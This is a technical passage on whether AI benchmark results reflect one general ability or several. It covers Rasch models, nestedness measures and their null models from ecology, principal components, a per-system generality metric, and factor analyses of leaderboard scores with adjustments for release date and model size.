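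The difference also affects how results should be reported. If the Rasch model is correct, the number of tasks an AI system solved contains all the information in the results about its ability, so it doesn't matter which tasks they were. If the two-parameter model is correct, the best summary is still one number, but each solved task must be weighted by its discrimination.

When two tasks share a discrimination a, the formula for reversals becomes 1 / (1 + e^(ad)). With a = 3, tasks one unit apart are as rarely out of order as tasks three units apart in the Rasch model. As a grows, the chance of a reversal approaches zero, and the limit is a perfect Guttman scale. A matrix can therefore become more nested because its tasks are less noisy, with no change in the number of abilities.

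Guessing has the opposite effect. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) describes a three-parameter version that gives even the weakest systems a minimum chance of success. For multiple-choice questions with four options, that minimum is about 25%, so a model that knew none of the answers would solve about a quarter of the hardest questions and fail about three quarters of the easiest. The paper also allows for tasks with negative discrimination, on which stronger systems do worse, and treats this as a sign that the task is unusual.

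Some differences between models are hard to explain with one ability and chance. Luo and colleagues compare OpenBuddy and Smaug, two versions of Llama-3-70B whose totals on the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard differ by only seven answers out of 5,761. The Rasch model would give them almost equal chances of answering each question correctly. Yet OpenBuddy did better on questions about the order of adjectives, and Smaug did better on logical deduction with three objects.

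A systematic difference like this may not be a difference in skill. Luo and colleagues also describe two versions of Mistral 7B that score almost the same on 250 questions about humorous misspellings of names. One did about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the other did about 35 points better when it was C. They chose these pairs as illustrations, so the gaps are probably larger than usual. But an evaluator who inferred two kinds of verbal ability from the exceptions in this second pair might only have found a preference for certain letters.

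### The components of a perfect ladder

Researchers often judge the number of abilities from principal components instead of nestedness. One summary they use is effective dimensionality, which Sha and Zhao apply to benchmarks. If the components capture shares p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on of the total variance,

effective dimensionality = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …).

It equals 1 when a single component captures all the variance, and K when K components have equal shares. Sha and Zhao describe a value of 1 as meaning that all tasks rank models the same way. But the value is 2.5 for a large perfect ladder with evenly spread abilities and difficulties, even though no two tasks in it ever rank a pair of models in opposite orders. The first component captures only 61% of the variance.

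The derivation uses formulas that Davis-Stober, Doignon and Suck (2015) prove in *A Note on the Eigensystem of the Covariance Matrix*. The setup has n tasks, numbered from easiest to hardest, and N = n + 1 models, one for each possible total from 0 to n.

1. **Find the covariances.** A share (N − i)/N of the models solve task i. Every model that solves a harder task j also solves task i, so the covariance between them is i(N − j)/N².
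2. **Invert the covariance matrix.** The inverse is N times a very simple matrix, with 2 in every diagonal cell, −1 in the cells next to the diagonal and 0 everywhere else.
3. **Find the variance of each component.** Mathematicians already knew the eigenvalues of the simple matrix, which are 2 − 2cos(kπ/N) for k = 1, 2, …, n. The variance of the kth component is therefore 1 / [N(2 − 2cos(kπ/N))].
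4. **Let the ladder grow.** When x is small, 2 − 2cos x is close to x², so the variance of the kth component approaches N/(π²k²). The total variance approaches N/6. Dividing one by the other gives a share of 6/(π²k²).

The first three shares are 61%, 15% and 7%. Summing the squares of all the shares gives 0.4, and 1/0.4 is 2.5.

If the researcher first rescales every task to have the same variance, the components come from correlations instead of covariances. Citing a 1987 paper by Rebecca Zwick, Davis-Stober and colleagues give the variance of the kth component as (n + 1) / [k(k + 1)]. These variances sum to n, so in a large ladder the shares approach 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and the effective dimensionality is about 3.45. The effective dimensionality of the same perfectly nested matrix therefore depends on a routine choice about scaling.

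Neither value is close to that of a random matrix. Sha and Zhao estimate that a random matrix with T tasks and N models has an effective dimensionality of about TN/(T + N), which is about 50 for 100 tasks and 101 models. An analyst could therefore easily tell the ladder from noise, but could not tell from an effective dimensionality of 2.5 whether there is one ability or two or three.

The extra components arise because two tasks of unequal difficulty cannot correlate perfectly when each result is either a pass or a fail. Suppose 90% of models solve one task, 10% solve another, and every model that solves the second also solves the first. The nesting is perfect, but the correlation is only 0.11. Two tasks with nearly the same number of solvers can have a correlation close to 1. Factor analysis therefore tends to separate the easy tasks from the hard ones, as if they needed different abilities.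 Psychologists call these spurious dimensions difficulty factors.

In Stouffer, Guttman and colleagues' *Measurement and Prediction* (1950), Guttman analysed a perfect scale of five questions with equal numbers of people at each total score. He found components with shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.06 and 0.04, exactly what Zwick's formula gives for five tasks. Lord's *Some Relations Between Guttman's Principal Components of Scale Analysis* (1957) connected Guttman's components with those of an ordinary factor analysis.

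In a perfect scale, a person's rank alone can reproduce all their answers, yet the answers have as many components as there are kinds of question. Guttman called this a paradox and resolved it by showing that every component is a function of rank. The first component rises steadily from the lowest rank to the highest. The second is U-shaped, so people at both ends score high and those in the middle score low. Each later component has one more bend. Guttman interpreted the second component of an attitude scale as intensity, because people with extreme opinions tend to hold them more strongly.

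If a success matrix forms a ladder, its second component would give easy tasks positive weights and hard tasks negative ones. A researcher might name this component "basic versus advanced skills". Plotting each model's score on the second component against its score on the first would help test that interpretation. If the points form a clean U, one order of models explains both components. Guttman found no such regular relationship in data that did not form a scale. Real results are noisy, so even a one-ability benchmark would give a blurred curve. Still, a second component with no regular relationship to the first would be much better evidence of another ability than the component's size alone.

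One common remedy is the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each pass or fail depends on whether a hidden, normally distributed score exceeds a threshold, and estimates how the hidden scores correlate. In a perfect ladder, all the tetrachoric correlations are 1, and the extra components disappear. Sha and Zhao find that this correction roughly halves the effective dimensionality of benchmarks. Guttman warned that the hidden scores might not exist. He constructed three yes-or-no questions with tetrachoric correlations of +1 between the first and second, +1 between the second and third, and −1 between the first and third. No set of scores could have those correlations. He also noted that tetrachoric correlations usually produce several factors when a scale is good but imperfect.

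A large first component can also appear without any nesting. Suppose half the models solve only tasks 1 and 2, and the other half solve only tasks 3 and 4. A model's group determines its whole row, so a single component captures all the variance. But neither group's solved tasks are a subset of the other's, and every model has the same total score. The next table compares this case with the large ladder and with 100 equally hard tasks that follow the Rasch model, where the models' abilities have a standard deviation of 1.

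| Success matrix | Loevinger's H | First-component share | Effective dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large perfect ladder | 1 | 61% | 2.5 |
| 100 equally hard tasks, Rasch model | 0.17 | 18% | 25 |
| Two groups with different skills | −0.33 | 100% | 1 |

The second row has by far the highest effective dimensionality, even though it was built with only one ability. Sha and Zhao warn that binary results inflate the measure and treat it as an upper limit on the number of independent dimensions. The third row is a problem for using it even as an upper limit, because two skills that exclude each other count as one dimension.

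The invented example of four models shows the same insensitivity. When the specialist D replaces the ladder version, H falls from 1 to 0.2, but the first-component share, calculated from covariances, only falls from 68% to 65%, and effective dimensionality rises from 1.92 to 1.96. The meaning of the component does change. In the specialist version, task 4 has a negative weight and the other three have positive weights, so a model improves its score on the component by failing task 4. Anyone who reports a first-component share as evidence of a general ability should therefore also report whether all the weights have the same sign.

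### Measuring the generality of one model

Nestedness and principal components both describe a group of models. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposes a measure that applies to one system at a time. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo had used a pocket calculator to explain the idea behind an earlier version. An ordinary calculator fails only on numbers too large for its display, and people still consider it a general tool for multiplication. They would not say the same of a calculator that could multiply only even numbers, because it would fail even on easy problems with odd numbers.

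The calculation needs a difficulty for every task, on a scale that starts at 0:

1. **Draw the curve.** For each difficulty h, find the share of tasks that the system solves, ψ(h).
2. **Calculate the capability.** This is the area under the curve, Ψ.
3. **Find the average difficulty of its successes.** Call this m. It gives each difficulty level a weight equal to the share of tasks solved there.
4. **Calculate the spread.** The formula is S = √[Ψ(2m − Ψ)]. Generality is 1/S.

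If a system solves everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing beyond it, m is Ψ/2, the spread is 0 and the generality is infinite. The spread increases when a system fails easier tasks but solves harder ones. The table lists three systems with the same capability on a scale from 0 to 4. If tasks 1 to 4 each cover one unit of difficulty, the first and last systems correspond to the two versions of D.

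| System | Capability | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Solves everything from 0 to 1 (D, ladder version) | 1 | 0 |
| Solves a random quarter of the tasks at every difficulty | 1 | 1.73 |
| Solves only tasks from 3 to 4 (D, specialist version) | 1 | 2.45 |

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also define a normalised generality, which is 1 for the first pattern, 0 for the second and −1 for the third. If an evaluator published both capability and generality, readers would see that D's profile is unusual, but they would still have to look at the tasks to learn what D can do.

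For a system whose success rate falls steadily from 100% to 0% as difficulty increases, the spread is the standard deviation of the difficulty at which it begins to fail. Under the Rasch model, this is π/√3, or about 1.81 units, for every system whose curve fits within the difficulty scale. The model therefore assumes that all systems are equally general. A system with a much larger spread than the others would be evidence against that assumption.

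If every system in a group has a spread of 0, the success matrix is perfectly nested, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose every available model fails at a kind of task that is easy by some outside standard. Those tasks look hard in the success matrix, and the nesting can still be perfect. Measured against the outside standard, all the models would have a gap among the easy tasks and a lower generality.

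High generality does not prove that a system has a single ability either. Models A, B and C in the example have a spread of 0, even though they use programming for three tasks and chemistry for the fourth. Generality measures how well difficulty predicts a system's success, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues state that it does not replace the idea of a broad mental capacity behind many kinds of performance.

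They tested the measure on people, animals and machines. In one experiment, 496 people attempted 23 mazes. No single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance, but some individuals had very high generality. Some members of a group can therefore perform very regularly even when the group's strongest factor is weak. The low share alone does not rule out one underlying ability, because noisy pass-or-fail results can produce a low share even in the Rasch model, which assumes a single ability.

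Another experiment compared 48 people with 12 computer programs on finding the missing letter in a series. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions had high capability but lower generality than most of the people. They solved some difficult series with such progressions but failed simple series with other patterns, and a ranking by capability alone would have hidden this difference.

Unlike the results of a factor analysis, a system's generality does not depend on the other systems in the sample, provided that the difficulties come from the tasks themselves. This is an advantage because copies of an unusual AI system are easy to make, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that adding several to a sample can change the results of a factor analysis dramatically. To define difficulty, the researchers used features such as size and the number of steps for the mazes, and the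 amount of computation needed to generate the pattern for the letter series. If they had instead defined difficulty by how many systems fail a task, each system's generality would have depended on which systems were in the sample.

The result still depends on the choice of difficulty measure. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues evaluated 419 programs that classify iris flowers by species, and they measured how hard each flower is to classify in two ways. One measure was based on how many similar flowers belong to other species, and the other on how many conditions a decision tree needs to identify the flower. The most general program was a type of decision tree under the first measure and a support vector machine, a different kind of classifier, under the second.

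## How much nestedness row and column totals produce on their own

A success matrix can look nested even if all its models are equally able. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark are easy and half are hard, and every model has a 90% chance of solving each easy task and a 10% chance of solving each hard one. If one model solves a task, the chance that another model also solves it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. NODF's row score, which averages this overlap, would be about 82. If every task were equally hard and models solved half of them, the score would be about 50, so the uneven difficulty of the tasks alone adds about 32 points.

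Researchers therefore need to compare a raw nestedness score against a null model, a set of random matrices that share some chosen features with the real one. They measure the nestedness of each random matrix and see where the real score falls among them. They may report a z-score, the real score's distance from the random average in standard deviations, or a p-value, the share of random matrices with a score at least as extreme as the real one.

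### From loose to strict null models

Whether a matrix counts as more nested than chance depends on which of its features the random matrices share. Mariani and colleagues list three options for the row totals (ignore them, keep them on average or keep them exactly) and the same three for the column totals, which makes nine null models. The loosest keeps only the number of successes and gives every cell the same chance of holding one. The strictest, the fixed-margin null model, keeps every row and column total exactly.

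If we extend the invented ladder to five models and five tasks, the models solve 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 tasks, and the matrix has a NODF of 100. The table shows how often a random matrix would also reach 100.

| What the random matrices keep | Possible matrices | Matrices with a NODF of 100 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of successes | 3,268,760 | 14,400 | 0.4% |
| Each model's total | 2,500 | 120 | 4.8% |
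| Each model's total and each task's total | 1 | 1 | 100% |

At the usual 5% level, the ladder is significantly nested under the first two null models, but under the third it is exactly as nested as its row and column totals imply.

According to Mariani and colleagues, ecologists broadly agree that tests against the loosest null model detect significant nestedness where there is none. In AI evaluation, rejecting that null model would show only that tasks differ in difficulty or that AI models differ in strength, which nobody doubts. Tests against the fixed-margin null model are more likely to miss a real pattern.

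In other null models, strong models and easy tasks get more successes only on average. The simplest formula for the probability that a model succeeds at a task multiplies the model's total by the task's total and divides by the number of successes in the matrix. De Bie (2018) points out in *Explicit probabilistic models for databases and networks* that the result can exceed 1, so it is not always a valid probability. This happens even in the ladder of four models, where the formula gives the strongest model 4 × 4 / 10 = 1.6 on the easiest task.

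Bascompte and colleagues instead averaged the row's and column's success rates. The average never exceeds 1, but using it makes the totals more even. In the ladder of four models, A would solve 3.25 tasks on average instead of 4, and D would solve 1.75 instead of 1. More even totals generally produce less nesting, so the real matrix looks more unusual than it should.

The maximum-entropy null model avoids both problems. It gets every total right on average and is otherwise as random as possible. Each model i has a positive number xᵢ, each task j has a positive number yⱼ, and

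P(model i solves task j) = xᵢyⱼ / (1 + xᵢyⱼ).

A computer adjusts these numbers until the expected totals match the real ones.

### The study of 167 ecological networks

Payrató Borrás, Hernández and Moreno (2017), in *Breaking the spell of nestedness*, applied the maximum-entropy null model to 167 real networks. Of these, 133 linked plants to pollinators, 30 to animals that spread their seeds, and 4 to ants. NODF was within one standard deviation of the random average in 100 networks and within two in 158. If row and column totals explained all the nestedness, we would expect about 114 and 159.

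After correction for the number of tests, only three networks differed significantly from the random average. All three were small, with at most 55 species, and less nested than expected. In a repeat analysis using the spectral radius, 16 of the 167 networks were more nested than expected.

Row and column totals produce nestedness because a species with few partners has many more ways to link to a well-connected species than to a poorly connected one. Similarly, a weak model's few successes will mostly be on easy tasks, because that is where most successes are. Jonhson, Domínguez-García and Muñoz (2013), in *Factors Determining Nestedness in Complex Networks*, concluded that uneven totals explain most of the nestedness in real networks.

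Payrató Borrás and colleagues also rewired the networks to make them more nested and found that the totals became more uneven. The two changes had a correlation of 0.88. This is weaker evidence because their procedure only moved links to partners that already had more links, which tends to make the totals more uneven anyway.

The result also depends partly on the measure. In their 2020 comparison of 199 networks, Payrató‐Borràs and colleagues found that, by most measures, real networks were about as nested as their random counterparts. By temperature and discrepancy, however, many real networks were less nested than the random average.

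### The eight matrices of the specialist example

The specialist version of the four-model example is small enough to compare with its null model by hand. The models solve 4, 3, 2 and 1 tasks, and the tasks have 3, 3, 2 and 2 solvers. Eight matrices have these row and column totals. Model A solves every task in all eight, so the table lists only the tasks that the other models solve.

| B | C | D | Row score |
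|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 4 | 66.7 (the real matrix) |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 4 | 2 | 75 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2, 4 | 1 | 75 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2 | 3 | 66.7 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 1, 3 | 2 | 75 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3 | 1 | 75 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 1, 2 | 2 | 75 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2 | 1 | 75 |

The average row score is 72.9. The real matrix ties for the lowest score, 66.7, with the matrix in which tasks 3 and 4 trade places. The p-value is therefore 2/8, or 25%, so an evaluator could not reject the null model even though D solved a task that B and C failed. No result could have reached the 5% standard, because even a unique lowest score would have a p-value of 12.5%.

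Larger matrices have too many alternatives to list, so researchers sample them by making swaps. A program finds two models and two tasks where each model solves only the task that the other fails, then exchanges their results. In the real matrix, C solves task 1 but not task 4, and D does the reverse. Swapping these results gives the third row of the table. Swaps never change the row or column totals, and De Bie notes that a series of them can reach every matrix with the same totals.

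A perfect ladder contains no such pair of models, because the pair would break the nesting. No swap is possible, so only one matrix has the ladder's row and column totals. A null model that keeps both sets of totals exactly can therefore generate only the ladder itself, and a test against it cannot show that the ladder is unusually nested, however large the ladder is. *The ambiguity of nestedness under soft and hard constraints* (Bruno, Saracco and colleagues, 2020) shows that the same is true of the maximum-entropy null model. An AI model that solves every task must have a probability of 1 in each cell of its row, and the same reasoning, applied inwards from the full and empty rows and columns, fixes every other cell at 0 or 1.

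Nearly perfect ladders have a milder form of the problem, because only a few matrices have their margins and all of these are highly nested. Payrató‐Borràs and colleagues add that few other matrices have exactly the same margins when a matrix is small or dense. A benchmark that most models have nearly mastered produces a dense matrix.

Reichard, Janáč and colleagues (2017), in *Community assembly in Nothobranchius annual fishes*, faced this difficulty when they studied fish in temporary pools in and around Mozambique. Their matrices had few species, so their null model kept only the column totals fixed. They found nesting in the south of Mozambique but not in the centre. Nesting is easier to detect against a looser null model, so the positive result is less secure than the negative one.

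### Exact or average totals

Researchers disagree about whether random matrices should match the real totals exactly or only on average. Physicists call these hard and soft constraints. In the specialist example, the choice barely changes the individual probabilities. D solves task 4 in 12.5% of the matrices when the totals must match exactly and in about 10% when they must match only on average.

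The two sets of matrices differ more in how many tasks D solves. D always solves one task with exact totals, but it solves none in about 29% of the random matrices with average totals. For those matrices, researchers have to decide whether to include D when they average nestedness over all pairs of models.

Bruno and colleagues show that counting or leaving out species without partners can reverse the result. They compared 40 pollination networks with random networks that matched their row and column totals on average. Every network was less nested than the random average when they left those species out, but most were more nested when they counted them. For one network of 91 by 677 species, the stable variant of NODF was 4.7 standard deviations below the random average when they left those species out and 4.7 above it when they counted them.

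Keeping the totals exact removes this problem, but the measures still disagree. For the same network, ordinary NODF was 6.0 standard deviations below the random average, while stable NODF was 6.0 above it. Stable NODF was more than two standard deviations above the random average in 12 of the 40 networks, compared with only 2 for ordinary NODF. The finding that row and column totals explain nearly all nestedness in ecology is therefore less settled than the 167-network study suggests.

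Across the 40 networks, the raw values of two nestedness measures, NODF and a rescaled spectral radius, had a rank correlation of 0.96. After Bruno and colleagues removed the effect of exact totals, the two measures had a correlation of −0.88. Once the totals are fixed, NODF is higher when poorly connected species link to well-connected ones, while the spectral radius is higher when well-connected species link to one another.

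Bruno and colleagues recommend exact totals when the observed totals are free of error, and average totals when they are not. An AI model's total often changes between runs, which seems to favour average totals, but exact totals have an advantage when testing for a single ability.

### The same formula in psychology

The maximum-entropy null model and the Rasch model have the same formula. To convert one into the other, let x = e^θ and y = e^(−b), where θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty. Then xy = e^(θ − b), and the probability of success is

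e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b)) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ)).

De Bie calls the null model "formally identical to the Rasch model", so an ecologist who fits it to a success matrix is estimating abilities and difficulties. Rasch proposed his formula directly as a description of people taking tests, whereas the null model's maximum-entropy formula comes from assuming nothing about a matrix except its expected row and column totals.

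The fixed-margin null model is also connected to the Rasch model. Bolla and Elbanna (2018), in *Estimating parameters of a multipartite loglinear graph model via the EM algorithm*, derive the connection from the probability of a whole matrix:

1. **Multiply the cells.** Under the Rasch model, each success contributes e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b)), and each failure contributes 1 / (1 + e^(θ − b)).
2. **Separate the denominators.** They depend on the abilities and difficulties but not on which cells hold a 1, so they are the same for every matrix.
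3. **Collect the numerators.** If R₁, R₂ and so on are the models' totals, and C₁, C₂ and so on are the tasks' totals, the numerators multiply to e^(θ₁R₁ + θ₂R₂ + … − b₁C₁ − b₂C₂ − …).

Under the Rasch model, the probability of a matrix depends on its entries only through the row and column totals, so two matrices with the same totals are equally probable, whatever the abilities and difficulties. If the model holds in the specialist example, all eight matrices are equally likely given the totals.

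Comparing a matrix with the fixed-margin null model therefore tests the Rasch model. If an ecologist finds no pattern beyond the margins, a psychologist could report that the same matrix is consistent with one ability. Under the Rasch model, even a strong general ability does not make a matrix significantly more nested than its margins imply, because the totals already reflect the differences in ability. A large excess of nestedness would count against the model, as would a large shortfall.

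Howes (2023), in *Markov chain Monte Carlo Significance tests*, explains why exact totals suit this test. Nobody knows the true abilities and difficulties, but under the Rasch model the probability of a matrix no longer depends on them once the totals are fixed. If researchers instead estimate them from the real matrix and generate random matrices from the estimates, the test may be invalid, because the real and random matrices are not interchangeable even when the Rasch model is true. The maximum-entropy null model generates its random matrices from such estimates.

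Howes applies the exact test to a survey in which 316 people answered 24 questions about whether they would respond aggressively to frustrating situations. The test statistic measured how much better two Rasch models, one for each gender, fit the data than a single model for everyone. The statistic for the real data was the third largest when ranked with those for the random data, giving a p-value of 0.03. This suggests that the relative difficulty of the questions differed between men and women. An AI evaluator could compare two families of models in the same way.

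### What a departure could mean

Specialisms are one possible cause of a poor fit to the Rasch model. If some AI models are unusually good at chemistry and others at programming, weaker models will solve tasks that stronger ones fail, and will do so more often than the Rasch model predicts. But a poor fit can have other causes, so rejecting the Rasch model does not show that there are several abilities.

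Nestedness can also depart from what the Rasch model predicts if tasks differ in discrimination, even if there is only one ability. Tasks with low discrimination will have more exceptions to the nesting than predicted, and those with high discrimination will have fewer. The effect on the overall nestedness score depends on the mix of tasks.

The Rasch model also assumes that, given the abilities and difficulties, the result in one cell does not affect any other. This assumption can fail when a benchmark includes several questions about the same passage. A weak AI model that happens to interpret the passage correctly may answer all of them correctly, which would look like a special skill. Results can also be dependent across AI models when several are versions of the same original model and share its unexpected successes.

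### Why failing to reject is weak evidence

A test can also miss an obvious second ability. In the earlier example of two equal groups of models, one solving only tasks 1 and 2 and the other only tasks 3 and 4, every model solves the same number of tasks and every task is solved by the same number of models. Every matrix with these row and column totals therefore has a NODF of 0, so a test based on NODF could never reject the Rasch model, however many models there were. Counting the pairs of models with no solved task in common would reveal the two groups.

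Loevinger's H has this weakness for every matrix. For any two tasks, the number of order violations is the number of models that solve the harder task minus the number that solve both. Summed over all pairs of tasks, the first number depends only on the task totals, and the second depends only on the model totals, because a model that solves R tasks solves both tasks in R(R − 1)/2 pairs. The expected number of violations also depends only on these totals, so all eight matrices in the specialist example have the same H, 0.2.

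A high overall H therefore cannot show that a benchmark is more nested than its row and column totals would produce on their own, although the coefficients for single tasks can still vary. Jonhson and colleagues found a similar fault in an ecological index of nestedness, which depended only on how uneven the totals were.

Even a sensitive statistic and a large matrix would not rule out separate skills that rise together, as in the ladder of programming and chemistry tasks. Only one matrix has the row and column totals of such a ladder, so there is no other matrix to compare it with.

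## Factor studies of whole-benchmark scores

AI developers usually publish one average score per benchmark and rarely say which tasks a model solved. Most studies that estimate how many abilities AI models have therefore start from a table with models as rows and benchmarks as columns. Each cell holds a percentage instead of a 1 or a 0 for whether the model solved a particular task. If a single ability determines performance, a model that beats another on one benchmark should usually beat it on the others, and the columns should correlate strongly.

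### The case for one dimension

The research organisation Epoch AI compresses dozens of benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

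This is the two-parameter model applied to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, about 145, but different slopes. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the scores and not release dates or training compute. The method can compare models tested on different benchmarks if other models' results connect those benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports that 264 models have a score.

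Anyone can fit this formula to any table of scores, so the index alone does not show that models differ in only one ability. The evidence for a single ability is how closely the formula reproduces the scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used an earlier version with 39 benchmarks, reports a very good match.

Epoch AI also calculated rank correlations between 17 benchmarks, where every pair had at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (One passage of the analysis swaps the last two figures, but the gap is small either way.) A benchmark therefore typically predicts how models will rank on benchmarks in other categories almost as well as it does for benchmarks in its own.

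Five models are very few for a correlation, and Epoch AI warns that the range of release dates also affects the result. METR's Time Horizons, one of the benchmarks Epoch AI uses, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models so far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking is more likely to differ from those of other benchmarks.

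A larger and more complete table gives a similar result. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks from the leaderboard of the testing company Artificial Analysis. They found one factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor. With only one factor, a loading is the correlation between the benchmark and the factor, so the factor accounted for at least 58% of the variance in each benchmark's scores.

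In the same study, ten models also took a picture version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a classic intelligence test in which the test-taker completes a pattern. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few to establish that the two are unrelated, but the result is a reminder that a factor describes only the benchmarks included in the analysis.

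According to Krakauer and Zhu, an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac (2024) examined 591 models on twelve tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests and a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac interpreted this factor as general achievement, which is closer to accumulated knowledge than to the ability to solve new problems. Burnell and colleagues (2023) needed three factors to describe 29 models on 27 tasks.

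### How parallel analysis counts dimensions

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), the most detailed recent study, asks whether benchmarks that imitate paid work measure anything that academic benchmarks do not. Zhu saved a copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. It listed 548 configurations, each a single model at one setting for how much it reasons before answering. Of these, 421 had enough scores to include, but the main results rest on the 96 that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

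Four of the twelve benchmarks were economic. GDPval tests professional work, Terminal-Bench v2.1 tests command-line work, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking test whether a model can use software tools to serve a customer. The other eight covered academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79.

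To decide how many factors to keep, Zhu used parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965. It compares the real table with tables of random numbers:

1. **Find the eigenvalues.** The eigenvalue of each principal component is its variance, and the eigenvalues add up to the number of tests.
2. **Repeat with random tables.** Generate many tables with the same number of rows and columns but unrelated columns, and find their eigenvalues.
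3. **Compare them in order.** Keep the first component if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the first eigenvalues in the random tables. Do the same with the second, and continue until one fails.

The random tables are necessary because unrelated scores correlate by chance when there are few models. The average eigenvalue is always 1, but in random tables of 96 rows and 12 columns, the 95th percentile of the first eigenvalue was 1.79. Zhu's first eigenvalue was 9.53, or 79.4% of the total, well above the threshold of 1.79. The second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so parallel analysis kept one factor.

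This is much better evidence that the first factor is real than that no second factor exists. The first component left only 2.47 of the 12 units of variance for the other eleven, so the second would have needed 64% of that remainder to reach the threshold of 1.57. A second ability could therefore matter a great deal among models of similar overall strength and still fail the test.

Zhu also measured how dominant the first factor was. Principal components include variance specific to one benchmark, such as measurement noise, while factor analysis describes only common variance, which the benchmarks share. Zhu extracted three factors, and the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance. The three-factor solution was exploratory because parallel analysis supported only one factor, but a single factor would have accounted for 100% of the common variance by definition.

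### Removing the effect of release date

Because newer models tend to be better at everything, some researchers use date adjustment, which removes the part of each benchmark score that the model's release date predicts. For each benchmark, Zhu fitted a straight line to scores against release date, kept each model's distance above or below the line, and repeated the factor analysis on those distances.

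The effect on a single correlation is easy to calculate. Suppose two benchmarks have a correlation of r with each other, and correlations of s and t with release date. After the adjustment, their correlation is

(r − st) / √((1 − s²)(1 − t²)).

If the correlation between two benchmarks is 0.79 and each has a correlation of 0.7 with release date, the correlation adjusted for release date is 0.30/0.51, or about 0.59. If the original correlation were only 0.49, the adjusted correlation would be 0, and release date would account for the whole relationship.

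In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor's scores. Adjusting for date reduced the factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, a fall of 14.9 points. The 95% interval for this change ran from a fall of 32.7 points to a rise of 5.3, so the data are compatible with no effect. Before the analysis, Zhu had predicted a fall of at least 15 points, and reported the prediction as failed.

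The size of the fall also depended on whether configurations of the same model were counted separately. When Zhu kept only the best configuration of each model, leaving 89 rows, the first factor's share fell by 24.1 points from 90.2%. The adjustment did not remove the general factor in either case. Parallel analysis still kept exactly one factor in the adjusted scores of the 96 configurations.

Krakauer found the same pattern in a smaller sample of 19 models and five benchmarks. Removing the time trend reduced the share of variance explained by the first component from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.71. All ten correlations stayed positive.

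Adjusting scores for release date removes real progress, though it is often described as removing a distortion. A 2026 model that beats a 2023 model at both chemistry and programming really is better at both. Zhu makes this point and treats the adjustment as answering the narrower question of what the benchmarks measure beyond what can be inferred from a model's release date. The answer matters more to a buyer choosing between models released in the same month than to someone who wants to know how much more capable AI has become since 2023.

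The adjustment also cannot show whether there is one ability or many, because the first factor would shrink in either case if progress had been steady. The remaining factor need not be a single ability either, since developers release large and small models at the same time, and a large model may be better at every skill.

### Removing the effect of model size

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns ran a standard factor analysis on Open LLM Leaderboard scores for 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The leaderboard ranks models whose parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, are public. One dominant factor accounted for 72% of the common variance. Model size, usually measured by the number of parameters, accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor's scores, so Kearns suspected that the factor was largely a stand-in for size.

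Removing the part of each score that size predicted lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs of subtasks became slightly negatively correlated. The first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% of the total variance to 49%. Size therefore explains part of the general factor, but much of it remains among models of equal size. Parallel analysis kept five factors before the correction and six after it.

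Kearns then built a model in which size influences the abilities, and the abilities influence the scores through an S-shaped curve. It had no dominant factor, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. A version with the S-shaped curve but no correction for size gave nearly the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change came almost entirely from rescaling the scores.

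Zhu acknowledges initially making this mistake and choosing the 15-point threshold because of it. When Zhu applied a similar rescaling to the Artificial Analysis scores, the first factor's share rose to 91.8%. A routine choice about how to scale percentages can therefore raise or lower the share by more than date adjustment changed it.

### Predicting a benchmark from the others

Another test of a single score is how well it predicts results that were not used to calculate it. Zhu removed one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores twice, once from each model's average score on the other eleven and once from three factors calculated from those same eleven benchmarks. Zhu estimated the factors and fitted the predictions on four fifths of the models, then tested the predictions on the remaining fifth.

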